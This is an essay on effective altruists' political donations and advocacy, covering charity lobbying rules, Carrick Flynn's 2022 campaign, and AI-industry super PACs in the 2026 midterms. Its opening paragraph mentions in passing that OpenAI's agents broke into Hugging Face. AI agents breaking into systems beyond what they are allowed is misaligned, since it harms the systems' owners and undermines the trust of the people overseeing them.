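In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies.

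Only part of the $40 billion would go to AI safety, and the companies will also have plenty of money for lobbying. But if even a tenth went to AI safety, donors could no longer assume that their side had less money. They would have to compare both sides' budgets on each issue. Some donors would also be paying for advice on how to regulate the companies that had made them rich.

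## Party politics and candidates

A campaign against cages seeks one change in the law. Donors who help elect Rivera to get that change also support Rivera's other positions and add a seat to a party's total. In the US Congress, the majority party chooses the committee chairs and largely decides which bills reach a vote. A legislator who supports the cage ban can therefore help keep leaders in power who will never let it come to a vote.

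The formula for an advocate's expected gain, (2p − 1)V, shows how much those other positions can matter. Suppose the hen group is 90% sure about the ban, which has stakes of 10. Winning it is worth 8. Rivera's other decisions have stakes of 100, and the group, which hasn't studied them, is 45% confident that Rivera would handle them better than the opponent. That part is worth −10, so the endorsement does harm in expectation even though the group is nearly certain about hens. At 55% confidence it would be worth 18, and most of that would come from subjects the group knows nothing about. (The numbers are invented.)

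Ballot measures avoid this problem because people vote on the policy by itself. Elmore (2022), in *Should we be doing politics at all?*, counts them among the movement's greatest victories for farmed animals. One of them, California's Proposition 12, bans the sale of eggs from caged hens. Elmore worries that a small, organised group can use ballot measures so easily that its victories look illegitimate, and suggests that effective altruists should aim for landslides on contentious issues.

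### What the law lets a charity do

American charities can engage in some political advocacy, although effective altruists sometimes say they can't. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts, may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, whether with money or in statements. When a charity talks about policy, the tax authorities consider whether it names a candidate, mentions voting or speaks shortly before an election. The hen group could safely publish "pass the cage ban" in March. It would risk its tax exemption by publishing "Rivera's opponent wants hens in cages" in October, even if it never told anyone how to vote. Its staff can campaign for Rivera in their own time.

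Charities may also lobby for laws and ballot measures, provided that lobbying isn't a substantial part of what they do. Most can choose a fixed limit instead of this vague test: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in all. A group that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 on lobbying, including up to a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. Research that sets out the facts fully and fairly generally doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. The hen group's report could recommend the ban without counting toward the limit, as long as it didn't tell readers to call their legislators.

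Other organisations have more freedom. A "social welfare" group under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, and it can take part in elections as long as electioneering isn't its main activity. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, provided it doesn't coordinate with them. But as a reader of Transformer pointed out, donors can't deduct gifts to campaigns or to political 501(c)(4) groups. Someone who saves 30 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity can give a charity $1,000 for the same personal cost as giving a candidate $700, so the donation to the candidate has to do 43% more good per dollar to match the donation to the charity.

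### Reasons to stay out

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a well-known 2007 essay that politics damages people's reasoning. He wrote that once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it, because criticising one seems like helping the enemy. He advised writers making a point about rationality to avoid examples from current politics if they could, but said he was not asking for his blog to be apolitical.

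A member of the Effective Altruism Forum later proposed a much broader rule, that the movement should make being apolitical an official virtue, though individuals could still take sides. The proposal relied partly on Hanson's tug-of-war. The member also argued that effective altruism attracts people who dislike both parties, and feared a future in which the average effective altruist identified as a liberal first. Someone replied that the movement should treat political questions like any others, looking at the evidence and taking sides, but with higher standards.

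Geoffrey Miller, who replied to Elmore, thinks that the mostly left-leaning movement has too few conservatives to catch its biases, and that politics would absorb members and pull them away from their causes. But he doesn't object to campaigning against rat poison, Elmore's subject, because neither party has a position on it.

The risk to the movement's reputation is harder to judge, because a controversy usually does little damage but occasionally does a great deal. One Forum member's explanation is that as a controversy grows, more people feel obliged to comment on it, which makes it grow further. Suppose a partisan campaign loses the movement 1 unit of goodwill 95% of the time and 200 units the other 5%. The average loss is about 11 units, but a group that runs ten campaigns has a 60% chance of losing only 1 unit each time, and could then honestly report that such campaigns do almost no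 harm.

Much of this harm would fall on other people. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden made Trump supporters less willing to read its articles about vaccines, which other scientists had written. Likewise, a biosecurity adviser who has spent years winning the trust of Republican staff could lose it because of a campaign the adviser had no part in.

### What silence about politics costs

An effective altruist who writes about AI governance has argued that these norms do more harm than they appear to. Members defer a good deal to senior figures, so when no senior figure discusses politics in public, members conclude that politics can't matter much. Newcomers either draw the same conclusion or decide that the movement is missing something obvious. People who have studied the political situation don't publish what they learn, so nobody can build on it. Funders avoid research that is inherently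 political, and many of them are legally limited to funding nonpartisan charities.

The writer's main example is the American aid cuts. In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and by July it had closed the US Agency for International Development. The writer says this surprised most effective altruists, although it was probably the biggest event in global health this decade.

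More open discussion might not have predicted the closure. Trump had proposed deep aid cuts in his first term and Congress had refused them, so a careful analyst might well have expected the same again. But even a forecast that gave closure a 15% chance would have given health charities a reason to find out which programmes depended most on American money. The forecast would not have been partisan, since people who want less foreign aid could have used it too. The example therefore supports more political analysis, but not necessarily more political campaigning.

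The writer partly accepts this but still wants most members to stay nonpartisan. Some remedies are easy. For example, organisers could explain at events that people avoid partisan talk because of a rule, not because they think politics is unimportant. This would correct most of what newcomers misunderstand.

The more ambitious proposal is for advocacy movements to become bipartisan, with some members working openly as Republicans and others as Democrats, as the crypto industry's lobby does. This has an advantage over backing one party. If a donor helps a sympathetic Democrat win one seat and a sympathetic Republican win another, the cause gains two allies, while the balance between the parties stays about the same and the two candidates' other policies roughly cancel out.

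Fewer than 1% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey called themselves right-wing, so the Republican half of a bipartisan effort would be tiny or would have to come from outside. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) discusses the worry that giving to one party makes it harder for a donor to work in the other's administration. The person who shared it on the Forum thought that large gifts do enough good to outweigh this for almost everyone, but suggested that anyone planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more, presumably because a small gift can harm a career nearly as much as a large one.

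### Opposing one candidate

A few weeks before the 2020 presidential election, *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* argued that the movement should organise against Donald Trump. Trump had sought cuts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, halted funding for the World Health Organization, announced US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and cast doubt on the coming election. The post conceded that most partisan contests already attract too much money, but said this one was important enough to be an exception. It pointed out that the American Civil Liberties Union had grown greatly after publicly opposing Trump. It also proposed a panel to review candidates around the world and decide when organised support or opposition was worthwhile.

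This argument differs from the one for backing Rivera because of hens. Its premise is that almost the whole package is bad, so the unstudied positions are no longer a reason to hesitate. The aid cuts of 2025 also make the argument look better in retrospect, since they fit the post's earlier warning that Trump was wrecking the bipartisan consensus on global health.

The discussion still partly supports Yudkowsky. The post said that 17 of the 18 states with the most Covid cases per person had voted for Trump in 2016. A commenter checked deaths instead and found that about eight of the worst 12 states, including the top four, had not voted for him. Neither measure was clearly right, because the first outbreaks hit big cities before there were enough tests. But the author picked the statistic that suited the argument, and readers who agreed with the conclusion had little reason to check it.

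The post also cited the small number of Trump supporters in the movement as a sign that a campaign would not split it. One reader replied that members' agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because most were young, most young people opposed Trump, and few members had studied the issues from scratch. Another reader was afraid to say anything favourable about Trump, even in private. Someone responded by listing several good things about his foreign policy to show that it was easy. But that person had already called for Trump's defeat, and the risk was to people who might be seen as real supporters.

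A vote for Biden added one to his margin over Trump and a vote for Trump took one away, so abstaining was halfway between them. If Trump's victory would be a disaster, not voting was therefore half as bad as voting for him. This doesn't quite support some readers' argument that nobody can be neutral because staying out helps whoever wins.

The best objection was that members could oppose Trump without involving the movement. A donation has the same effect on an election with or without the name "effective altruism", and leaving the name off does less damage to colleagues who need Republican support. One commenter suggested that the most prominent figures should also stay out. Another said they would trust a panel on candidates more if its most common advice was to do nothing.

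By 2026 some effective altruists were publicly recommending political donations, not just donating quietly. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* advises American citizens and permanent residents to give directly to high-value candidates, and other donors to give to GiveWell's fund. Its case begins with Trump's attempt to overturn the election he lost in 2020.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

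In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a longtime effective altruist who had worked at research centres in Oxford and Washington, ran for the Democratic nomination in a new congressional district in Oregon. His first priority was preventing pandemics. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the movement's best-known new donor, paid for most of the campaign through a super PAC called Protect Our Future. The Protos article *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections* quotes an analyst who put the super PAC's spending at "several times the previous record" for one group in a House primary.

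Flynn came second of nine, with about half as many votes as the winner, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. According to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022), spending on Flynn's behalf totaled $14 million, or $1,217 a vote, compared with $101 for Salinas. One member estimated that individual effective altruists gave roughly $900,000 on top of the super PAC's money. Jeff Kaufman's household was among these donors, and it was their first gift to a political campaign since college, according to *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026).

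Daniel Eth drew mostly hopeful lessons in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*. Flynn had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, had voted in two of the previous 30 elections and had few local allies, and a future candidate could avoid all these problems. Eth guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they dedicated themselves to their local community. That seems very optimistic. If 5,000 of them tried, about 300 would reach Congress even at those minimums, though Eth presumably didn't mean that so many would try at once.

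A local Democratic organiser who replied to Eth thought the problem was the candidate's lack of substance. Voters had seen up to three of his advertisements in an hour of television and still asked what he had done. Federal records listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family as donors to his campaign, while more than 750 had given to Salinas. Effective altruists could have checked these records before donating.

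The episode is also a fair test of the claim about reasoning, because some supporters made a mistake that members of this movement would normally spot. Eth noticed them saying that the race would be very close because a betting market gave each leading candidate about a 50% chance. But a race can also have even odds because nobody knows much about it. If the expected margin is zero and the forecast error has a standard deviation of two percentage points, there is about a 20% chance that the final margin will be under half a point. If the standard deviation is ten points, that chance is only 4%, so a small shift in votes is about a fifth as likely to change the result.

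A Forum post urging donations quoted a poll that had Flynn four points behind, but left out that 26% of voters viewed him unfavourably, compared with 7% for Salinas. One prominent member thought that community leaders would socially punish anyone who criticised Flynn. Another doubted that, but agreed that people were challenging weak arguments for him less than weak arguments against him. This happened in a primary, between candidates of the same party, and hardly anyone in the movement had a prior loyalty to either.

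Eth was relieved that the bad press concerned cryptocurrency and Flynn's inexperience and didn't spread to effective altruism. That was true in May 2022, but FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. The collapse would have hurt the movement even if he had spent nothing in Oregon, but the campaign had already publicized his connection to it. The Economist's *America’s costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* had made the movement central to its account of the race. One quiet primary could show how much harm such a campaign usually does, but not the worst it could do.

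Two months after the primary, *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* argued that the movement would do better to influence existing officials than to seek office. The result in Oregon fits that advice. Salinas was an experienced legislator whom effective altruists might have persuaded to care about pandemics, but their best-known donor's super PAC spent nearly $1 million attacking her.

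### The 2026 midterms

Four years later, the fight over AI regulation brought much more money into American elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. One network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

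Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, which is the kind of bipartisanship the writer on AI governance recommends. The table shows their spending in some of the closest or most expensive contests, using figures from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
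| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
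| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's main AI safety law, and effective altruists had urged one another to donate to him. A primary in a safe seat largely avoids the problem of supporting a candidate's whole package of positions, because the party will hold the seat anyway and its candidates agree about most things. But that agreement can also mean it matters less who wins. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Public First had spent about $15 million on the race, although both Bores and Lasher wanted safeguards.

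The opposite problem arose in the Florida race, where Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat in a year when control of the House was at stake. A Public First donor who cared only about AI might have been happy with that, but one who also cared about foreign aid would have been helping the party that had just cut it.

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates of both parties. That total doesn't separate effective altruists from other donors, so their share is unclear. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously, because he feared that Leading the Future's money would frighten politicians into silence.

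Eliosoff's motive resembles the best defence of political philanthropy, which is that it offsets an opponent's money. If the aim is to let candidates speak freely, a donation can succeed even if the candidate loses. Leading the Future did pull back after the New York primary, and Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. But voters were also furious about data centres, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so it is unclear how much of the retreat was due to the safety donors.

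Win rates are an even worse guide for donors judging a political group, because safe seats inflate them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake, the crypto network that the AI groups modelled themselves on. A newsletter reported that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its $154.5 million went to losers.

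The safety side may not stay bipartisan. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, has raised $11.7 million. Its director told Curi that Republican leaders were at odds with most Americans on AI, and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". Some Democrats complain that by opposing certain Democrats, the group could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate. Trump's allies are attacking safety advocates connected with effective altruism.

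Advocates who want a federal AI law in the next two years will need Republicans who are willing to meet with them, even though Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Leading the Future fairly pointed out to Curi that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats can't supply those alone, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The movement's donors therefore have reason not to settle on one party, though the Democrats' win makes that tempting.
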